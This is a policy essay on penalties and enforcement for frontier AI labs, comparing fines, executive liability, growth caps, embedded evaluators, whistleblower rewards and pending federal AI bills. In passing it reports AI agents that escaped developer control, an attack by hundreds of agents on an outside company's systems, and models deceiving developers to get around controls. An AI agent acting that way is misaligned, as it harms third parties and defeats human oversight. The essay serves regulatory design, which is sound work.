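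Critics also object that these fines punish innocent shareholders. Coffee replies that big institutions now own over 70% of the shares in large public companies and could replace the managers. That reply doesn't work well for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board. Issuing new shares would not reduce either power. A fine would still cost founders and employees money on any ordinary shares they own, which might make them more careful.

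A share fine on OpenAI would raise a different problem because the company hasn't yet sold shares to the public. A court would have to estimate what the company is worth, and the fund might struggle to sell its stake. Scotland and Australia have studied share fines, but Coffee thinks the United States is unlikely to adopt them.

Share fines could partly solve the problem of judgment-proof small developers. If Wren is worth $5 million as a business, a court could take a 20% stake worth $1 million without taking any of its $100,000 in cash. But few investors want a fifth of a tiny private company, so the victims might get much less than $1 million for it.

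### Penalties for executives

A manager's fear of prison doesn't depend on how important the lab is to the economy, so Werle relies on prison when fines can't go high enough. But it is hard to prove that a senior person is guilty. Coffee argues that executives rarely order a crime and instead drop hints. Many employees follow these hints because they may well be fired for ignoring them and face only a remote risk of prison for following them.

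One American doctrine makes corporate officers easier to convict. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. Slabe explains that officers can be convicted under this doctrine even if they neither committed the violation nor knew about it, but can escape conviction by showing that they were powerless to prevent it. The doctrine comes from food and drug law, so Congress would have to write a similar duty for AI. Prosecutors could then charge the officer responsible for testing without proving that the officer knew agents had escaped.

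If prosecutors don't have to prove fault, the sentence will probably be lighter. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely limited crimes that require no proof of fault to those with modest penalties, and Park's fine was $250. Still, a modest penalty that prosecutors can obtain may deter an executive more than a long sentence they can almost never get.

Evidence on whether personal liability improves behaviour is thin, since Werle and Coffee argue mainly from incentives. The worry about scapegoats has more support. Coffee says Boeing offered up its former chief test pilot, Mark Forkner, to get its deferred prosecution agreement over the 737 MAX. A jury acquitted him in 2022. Even individuals who are convicted in corporate cases go to jail less often than others convicted of similar crimes, according to figures from Garrett that Werle cites.

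Coffee proposes penalising senior managers as a group through their pay. A court would forbid a convicted company on probation from giving its top executives more than a modest amount of shares. Nobody would have to prove which executive was to blame, and each executive would have a reason to restrain reckless colleagues. He doubts that many would leave for rivals, because much of their value lies in knowing how their own company works. I expect this to be less true of AI labs, where rivals do very similar work and compete for the same people. Founders who already own large stakes would also lose little from a limit on new shares.

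Personal penalties also encourage concealment. Suppose a lab faces a 10% chance of a $2 billion fine for a crime, and prosecutors promise to waive the fine if it confesses. Confessing saves the lab an expected $200 million, but it also turns its managers' 10% chance of punishment into a certainty, and in Werle's model the lab has to compensate them for that risk. If the punishment is as bad for them as losing $100 million, the extra compensation is $90 million and confessing is still worthwhile. If it is as bad as losing $300 million, the extra compensation is $270 million and the lab does better by keeping quiet. Werle therefore proposes that settlements require internal controls and an independent monitor, instead of relying on such a company to report itself.

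Executive liability would probably fall hardest on small developers. The owner of a small developer like Wren is likely to have approved the test, read the warnings and signed the contract, so prosecutors could easily prove who was responsible. In a lab with 5,000 employees, three different people might have done those things. A law could make responsibility easier to prove at large labs by requiring each lab to name one officer who must approve every dangerous test.

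### Capping growth, as with Wells Fargo

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing because its staff had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The order capped the bank's assets at $1.95 trillion, according to Schroeder and Anand (2025), in *Fed lifts Wells Fargo’s asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*. To have the cap lifted, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review of the changes. It also agreed to replace four directors that year.

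The cap lasted more than seven years. If the bank would otherwise have grown by 5% a year and earned 1% a year on the extra assets, the cap cost it about $30 billion in profit over seven years. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025), and Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) reports that the bank's shares surged. Investors evidently still thought the cap was expensive. By contrast, Coffee observes that a company's shares typically rise when it receives a record fine.

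This penalty avoided the ceiling for two reasons. The bank kept its licence, its cash and its existing customers, so the cap didn't threaten a financial crisis. The cap also stayed until the bank met the conditions, so the Federal Reserve didn't need to act again to keep up the pressure. A deferred prosecution agreement, by contrast, normally expires on a set date. Regulators used a similar cap on TD Bank's American business in 2024.

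The cap's effect on Wells Fargo's conduct is less clear. House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed further problems during those years, including a $385 million insurance settlement and a $35 million fine over its treatment of investment clients. Some of this conduct may predate the cap, and nobody can know how the bank would have behaved without it. Reform was slow, and the Federal Reserve (2026) did not end the rest of the order until March 2026, after a second outside review.

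A similar cap could be severe for a growing lab. If Anthropic's revenue of about $17 billion a quarter would otherwise grow 20% each quarter, holding it there for a year would cost the company more than $40 billion in sales. OpenAI's revenue was flat that autumn, so a cap then would have cost it almost nothing.

Capping a lab's computing power would hurt either company, but it could again harm bystanders. Anthropic can't escape about 80% of its planned spending with its main infrastructure partners, according to Dina, so it would have to keep paying for chips it wasn't allowed to use, whereas Wells Fargo didn't have to pay for assets it wasn't allowed to acquire. A better penalty would forbid the lab only from training more capable models and let it use all its chips to serve customers with existing ones.

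Seven years is also far too long for AI, since a lab that stopped training for even one year might never catch up. A cap could therefore destroy a lab slowly, in which case the lab would expect the government to give in. Clear conditions and a review every few months would make the cap more credible, because the lab could end it by fixing the problem.

A year-long ban on taking new customers would hurt Wren more than any lab. Investors fund startups because they expect them to grow, so a startup that can't add customers for a year may run out of money. A court could instead restrict only the feature that caused the harm.

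### Withdrawing a model or pausing its use

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU can already restrict access to a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. A lab that lost access to the European market would lose sales every day until it complied. That could deter it more than a fine it can appeal for years, although it could also challenge the restriction in court.

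Withdrawing a model would hurt customers that did nothing wrong, such as hospitals and software companies that rely on it. Officials who hear from enough of them may back down, as the US government did within three weeks in June. A milder penalty would do less harm and be easier to sustain. Officials could leave the previous version on sale, or let existing customers keep the model while barring the lab from signing up new ones.

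A pause on internal use avoids most of this objection. If a court forbids a lab to run its newest unreleased model, customers lose nothing they already have, while the lab loses time to its rivals. A pause also fits the risk better in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where the main model was one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. But it is harder to verify than a ban on sales, which customers would notice. The lab could secretly keep using the model, so an inspector with access to its computers would have to check.

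Small developers are vulnerable to orders to withdraw a model. Wren has only one product, so withdrawing it for a month could end the business. A small developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't recall the copies, so ordering it to do so would punish the developer without making anyone safer.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Every penalty so far assumes that the state can win a case. Existing criminal law makes that difficult when an AI agent acts without instructions. Slabe proposes a new offence with two elements:

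1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by law. Prosecutors would not have to show that the system knew or intended anything.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes using it internally.

The company escapes conviction if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe puts the burden of proof on the company because it holds most of the evidence.

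Mihailis Diamantis would instead treat an AI system much like an employee. If a company controls the system and benefits from what it does, the system's acts would count as the company's own. Courts could then apply every existing corporate crime to AI. Slabe has three objections. The company's precautions would have no bearing on its guilt. Prosecutors would have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which could be hard to prove. And they would still have to fit whatever the AI did to the definition of an existing crime.

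The two approaches would treat the Hugging Face attack differently. Under Diamantis's, prosecutors could argue that about 700 agents working for two and a half days showed a clear intention to break in, and OpenAI's safeguards would be no defence. Under Slabe's, the trial would be about those safeguards, and OpenAI would have to explain why they were reasonable if it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, as California alleges. But if Slabe's offence had a harm threshold as high as SB 53's, it would not cover the attack, even though the attack prompted the proposal.

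Either approach could make punishment more likely without raising the penalty ceiling. If the chance of punishment rose from 10% to 25%, the fine needed to deter the $1.25 billion violation described earlier would fall from $12.5 billion to $5 billion, below the assumed ceiling of $10 billion. Slabe points out that a conviction can also support an order to withdraw a model.

Slabe's defence answers the worry about over-deterrence well, because a careful lab can avoid conviction. It also gives labs a reason to keep records, since a lab without them would struggle to prove it had been careful. Diamantis's approach is riskier for a careful lab, which could be convicted despite taking every reasonable precaution.

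A company with a compliance department can more easily prove that it took reasonable precautions, so Slabe's offence could catch a small developer that was careful but kept few records. The British fraud offence that Slabe uses as his model avoids this by covering only large organisations, those that meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, over £36 million in turnover and over £18 million in assets. Such a rule would exempt Wren, but also a 50-person lab that had trained a dangerous model cheaply. A threshold based on what the system can do would cover that lab and still exempt most startups.

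## What would make regulators find violations and act on them?

A regulator is more likely to find a frontier lab's violations if it has its own staff inside the lab, chooses the lab's auditors and rewards employees who report wrongdoing. It is more likely to act on them if the law sets the response in advance and someone else can sue when the regulator does nothing. Most of these methods have failed somewhere, often because the people checking the company had grown too close to it.

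To punish a violation, officials have to find it, decide to act and then win. Suppose the chances of these are 50%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to the 10% chance of punishment in the earlier examples. The table shows the fine needed to deter the $1.25 billion violation from earlier.

| | Find it | Act | Win | Chance of punishment | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | $12.5 billion |
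| Better detection | 90% | 40% | 50% | 18% | $6.9 billion |
| A duty to act | 50% | 90% | 50% | 22.5% | $5.6 billion |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 50% | 40.5% | $3.1 billion |

Either change alone would bring the fine below that lab's assumed ceiling of $10 billion.

A 50% chance of detection may be too high an estimate. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that about two-thirds of corporate frauds normally stay hidden. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look hard at the books. The paper bases its estimate on the extra frauds that then came to light at those clients.

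### Evaluators inside the labs

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company released it or used it internally. Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. They can walk around the site and read its records without asking first, and the commission rotates them after a few years so that they don't get too close to the staff. An evaluator stationed at an AI lab could read the logs of agent tests in the same way, and might have spotted the losses of control that California alleges happened at OpenAI.

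But inspectors on site can still miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout the years the hole was forming. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had suspected cracks at the plant and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of 2001, but then let it run until February. The commission's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to spare the owner the expense of an earlier shutdown.

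Bank examiners who work inside the largest American banks have had similar trouble. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report found that the supervisors deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. At Wells Fargo, examiners knew by January 2010 of about 700 internal complaints that staff were gaming sales targets, but the examiners didn't follow up properly. The scandal over accounts that customers hadn't asked for became public six years later.

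These cases show that embedded staff can fail, but not that banks would behave as well without them. Supervisors give more attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares those banks with similar banks in other districts that get less attention because they aren't among the largest there. The banks that got more attention made safer loans and were no less profitable. That is evidence for closer supervision in general, though the study didn't test whether examiners should work inside the bank.

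A regulator could check the evaluators embedded in a lab by having a second team, based elsewhere, read a sample of the lab's logs and compare findings. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, supports this idea. State and federal regulators take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, and federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did.

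There are too many small developers for each to have its own evaluator, but a regulator could inspect a random sample. If it inspected 50 small developers and found violations at 10, it could estimate that about 20% of all small developers break the rules, give or take 11 percentage points. Every comparison of how often small and large companies break the rules without being penalized currently lacks this estimate.

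### Who pays the auditors?

A government can also leave the checking to private auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Auditors have a reason to please the labs that hire them. METR and Redwood Research, for example, agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards when they investigated the July attack.

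The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe how they changed the rules for a random half of 473 factories:

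1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the factory.
3. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

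AI labs could pay into a similar fund and let the regulator assign their auditors. The hard part would be repeating the measurements, because two honest teams may disagree about whether a lab's safeguards were adequate, which is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney. Rechecks would work best on simple facts, such as whether the lab ran a promised test and what the log showed.

The government could also do the audits itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, notes that with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch. But a rule that officials must review each model depends on how well their agency is staffed. In this framework, that agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),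 the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

### Reports and informants

Labs learn about most incidents first, so regulators need labs to report them. SB 53's definition of an incident was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face attack. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would have helped, because its definition didn't require actual harm. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which the state laws include. A better definition would include those cases and still not require actual harm.

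Developers also need a reason to report their own mistakes. American pilots can report safety problems to a confidential system run by NASA. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. An AI law could also waive penalties for accidental violations that developers report promptly, and reserve its largest fines for developers that hide them. This would help small developers too, because filing a short report costs much less than hiring a lawyer.

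Companies that mean to hide something won't report it, so regulators also depend on informants. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. When management didn't reveal the fraud, employees revealed it in 17% of cases, journalists and industry regulators in about 13% each, auditors in about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission in only 7%.

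Financial rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. In health care, a federal law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, quit under pressure or had their job changed significantly.

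Paying informants works only if the fines are large. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so at those rates an employee who exposed a violation would get at most $300,000. Someone with $5 million in unvested shares would be foolish to risk them for that amount. The EU's maximum fine on a lab with $50 billion in revenue would produce a reward of $150 million to $450 million, which would tempt nearly anyone.

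Whistleblower rewards would also direct attention toward the labs, and are one of the few enforcement tools that naturally favour pursuing the biggest violators. An employee who exposed Wren, the 20-person developer with $100,000 in the bank, could receive $30,000 at most.

Whistleblowers have had less attention in Congress than audits. The June draft included whistleblower protections taken from bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But in a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) listed mandatory independent audits among its minimum demands and whistleblower protections only among other measures that deserve attention. If AI violations resemble corporate fraud, whistleblower protections should rank above audits.

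### Rules that force a response

US banking law has tried to take away regulators' discretion to do nothing. In the 1980s, regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and taxpayers eventually paid more than $100 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action. As a bank's capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses) falls, the law requires stronger measures:

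1. When the bank becomes undercapitalised, it must submit a recovery plan, limit its growth and stop paying dividends.
2. If its capital falls further, regulators must take additional steps, such as forcing it to raise money or replace managers.
3. If its capital falls to 2% of its assets or less, regulators generally have 90 days to take it over or explain in writing why another course is better.

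The results have been mixed. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2007 that regulators generally took the required steps. But in 2011 it reported that every bank that had gone through the process since 2008 and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. By the time a bank's reported capital falls, it is often too late. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when it collapsed in March 2023.

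Regulators can also help a company avoid the trigger. In May 2008 the Californian bank IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company, and its regulator let it record the money as if it had arrived by the end of March. This officially kept IndyMac in the top category, but the bank failed two months later.

An AI version might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Trigger | Required response | Who can lift it |
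|---|---|---|
| An agent enters an outsider's computer system without permission | The lab stops using that model internally within 24 hours | Government evaluators, once the lab fixes the fault |
| Three losses of control in 30 days | The lab stops that type of test | The regulator, with published reasons |
| A late incident report | A fine for every day of delay | A court |

Rules that trigger penalties automatically are useful against a company that is too big to jail, because officials would need a reason to stop a penalty that has already begun rather than the courage to impose one during a crisis. The penalties also have to be mild enough to stay in force, so a pause in one kind of test would work better than closing the lab.

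A badly chosen trigger could punish labs for honest monitoring, because a lab that watches its agents closely will discover more losses of control than one that barely looks, and so would trip the second rule more often. The rule should therefore count only losses that the lab failed to contain or report promptly, and rely where possible on logs that evaluators can read directly.

### When officials still do nothing

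American judges have little power over lenient settlements. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that a judge can't reject a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) because the terms seem too soft. Judge O'Connor later had to accept Boeing's last deal despite his misgivings. Werle proposes a statute that would let courts review the substance of settlements with companies that are too big to jail.

Britain already requires something similar for companies of every size. A judge must find that each deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate, and must publish the reasons. When Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £497 million over bribery in 2017, the judge approved the deal, though he wrote that his first reaction was to wonder when any company would be prosecuted if Rolls-Royce wasn't.

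British judges approved the first dozen deferred prosecution agreements that prosecutors brought them. This could mean the review is a formality, or that prosecutors negotiate harder because they know a judge will read the result. The record on managers, who matter most in Werle's model, is poor. For example, prosecutors dropped their investigation of individuals at Rolls-Royce in 2019. Britain's rule also applies only when prosecutors bring a settlement, so it does nothing about cases they never start.

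Under a 1985 Supreme Court ruling, US courts generally won't review a regulator's decision not to act unless a statute gives the courts a standard to apply. A legislature could require the regulator to publish its reasons within, say, 90 days of a serious incident. Banking law has a similar rule, which requires an inspector general to report on what the bank's regulators did wrong when a failed bank causes a large loss. European privacy law goes further and lets people take a regulator to court if it ignores their complaint for three months.

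Private citizens can sometimes enforce a law themselves. Under the US Clean Water Act, people affected by pollution can sue the polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case diligently. Any penalty goes to the Treasury, but the winners can recover their legal costs. An AI law could give researchers or customers a similar right. They should probably be able to sue only large labs, because many lawsuits over missing paperwork could ruin a small developer that had harmed nobody.

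A simpler way to make enforcement more likely is to have several public enforcers. If three each have a 40% chance of acting and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 78%. Enforcers often rely on the same evidence and watch what the others do, so the actual chance would be lower.

California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But state regulators can be more lenient than federal ones, as they were in the study of bank examiners, perhaps because they worried about local jobs and credit.

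### The federal bills in December 2026

Congress could reduce the number of enforcers by overriding state laws, and early drafts of federal AI legislation would have done so. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but considered it harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

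Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and its two main rivals don't override them either. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | A House Democrat | A Senate Democrat | Two House Democrats and a Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
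| What a model must pass | No binding federal standards | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency powers almost immediately |
| Does it override stronger state laws? | No | No | No |
| Form in early December | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |

SAFE AI would do the most to help regulators detect violations. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a victim like Hugging Face could sue without proving that the developer intended the attack. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and mandatory incident reporting in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). MONITOR would give officials the most regular chance to act, since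 they would have to approve every advanced model before it went on sale.

None of this requires officials to act. Hashim and colleagues describe all three bills as giving the government the *power* to block dangerous models, so officials who feared for the economy could choose not to use it. MONITOR comes closest to solving this, because a lab would have to wait to release a model if officials did nothing. But it covers releases, and the July attack happened during a test.

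Weaker proposals were also circulating in the Senate that autumn. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies. Other senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that this draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state laws.

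No bill is close to becoming law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Most of SAFE AI's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, evaluators might not enter the labs until September 2028.

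### Secrecy, expertise and money

Labs can reasonably worry that evaluators will leak their secrets. A stolen model or training method could be worth billions to a rival or a foreign government, and governments get hacked. In 2015 the US government admitted that intruders had taken the personal records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. Evaluators could reduce this risk by working only on the lab's own computers and taking no copies of the model. Bank examiners already face criminal penalties for disclosing what they learn.

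Finding people who understand the models is harder. Ordinary federal salaries stop at around $200,000, far below what frontier labs pay good researchers. Congress lets bank regulators set their own pay scales and could do the same for AI regulators. At $500,000 each, 150 evaluators would cost $75 million a year, or about 0.06% of the combined yearly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Some evaluators would still leave to join a lab, and might go easy on that lab while inspecting it. A two-year ban on working for any lab they had inspected would help, though it would also deter some applicants.

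The labs could pay for this through fees. Nuclear plants cover most of their regulator's budget, at roughly $5 million per reactor a year. The EU charges the largest online platforms for their own supervision, but caps the fee at 0.05% of worldwide profit, so a loss-making lab like OpenAI would pay nothing under the same formula. A fee based on revenue or computing power would avoid that.

Fees can encourage capture if companies choose whom to pay. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched federal regulators, moving to an agency that depended on fees from the institutions it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress later abolished the agency. Labs could seek out lenient supervision in the same way under FRONTIER or MONITOR if they pick their own verification organisations and the organisations compete for their business. A compulsory fee paid into a common fund removes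 the incentive to be lenient, because the regulator gets the money however strict it is.

### How to spare small developers

Embedded evaluators make sense only for a handful of companies, so a law has to specify which ones. The July version of FRONTIER covered developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, then set higher tiers based on how much a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI development over 36 months, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). These spending tiers are close to the trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. The June draft used a simpler filter, exempting any developer with $50 million or less in revenue.

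For developers below these thresholds, regulators can keep the duties simple and warn before they fine. Texas's general AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can seek a penalty. The federal workplace-safety agency reduces fines by up to 70% for employers with 25 or fewer staff. If both rules applied, Wren could correct a missing document without being fined, and would pay a smaller fine if it didn't.

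A warning is much too generous for a frontier lab, which could skip a safety test without penalty until the warning arrived. Yet the Texas law offers warnings to companies of every size. A better rule would offer them only to small developers, and only for violations they can undo, which excludes deliberate fraud and serious injuries.

Size thresholds still miss a small lab that makes a dangerous model cheaply. CAISI could offer any developer free tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Small developers would face strict duties only if their models showed those abilities in the tests. Some developers would avoid testing for that reason, so the regulator would also need the power to test any model already on sale. For nearly every company like Wren, the test would confirm that the product poses no catastrophic risk.
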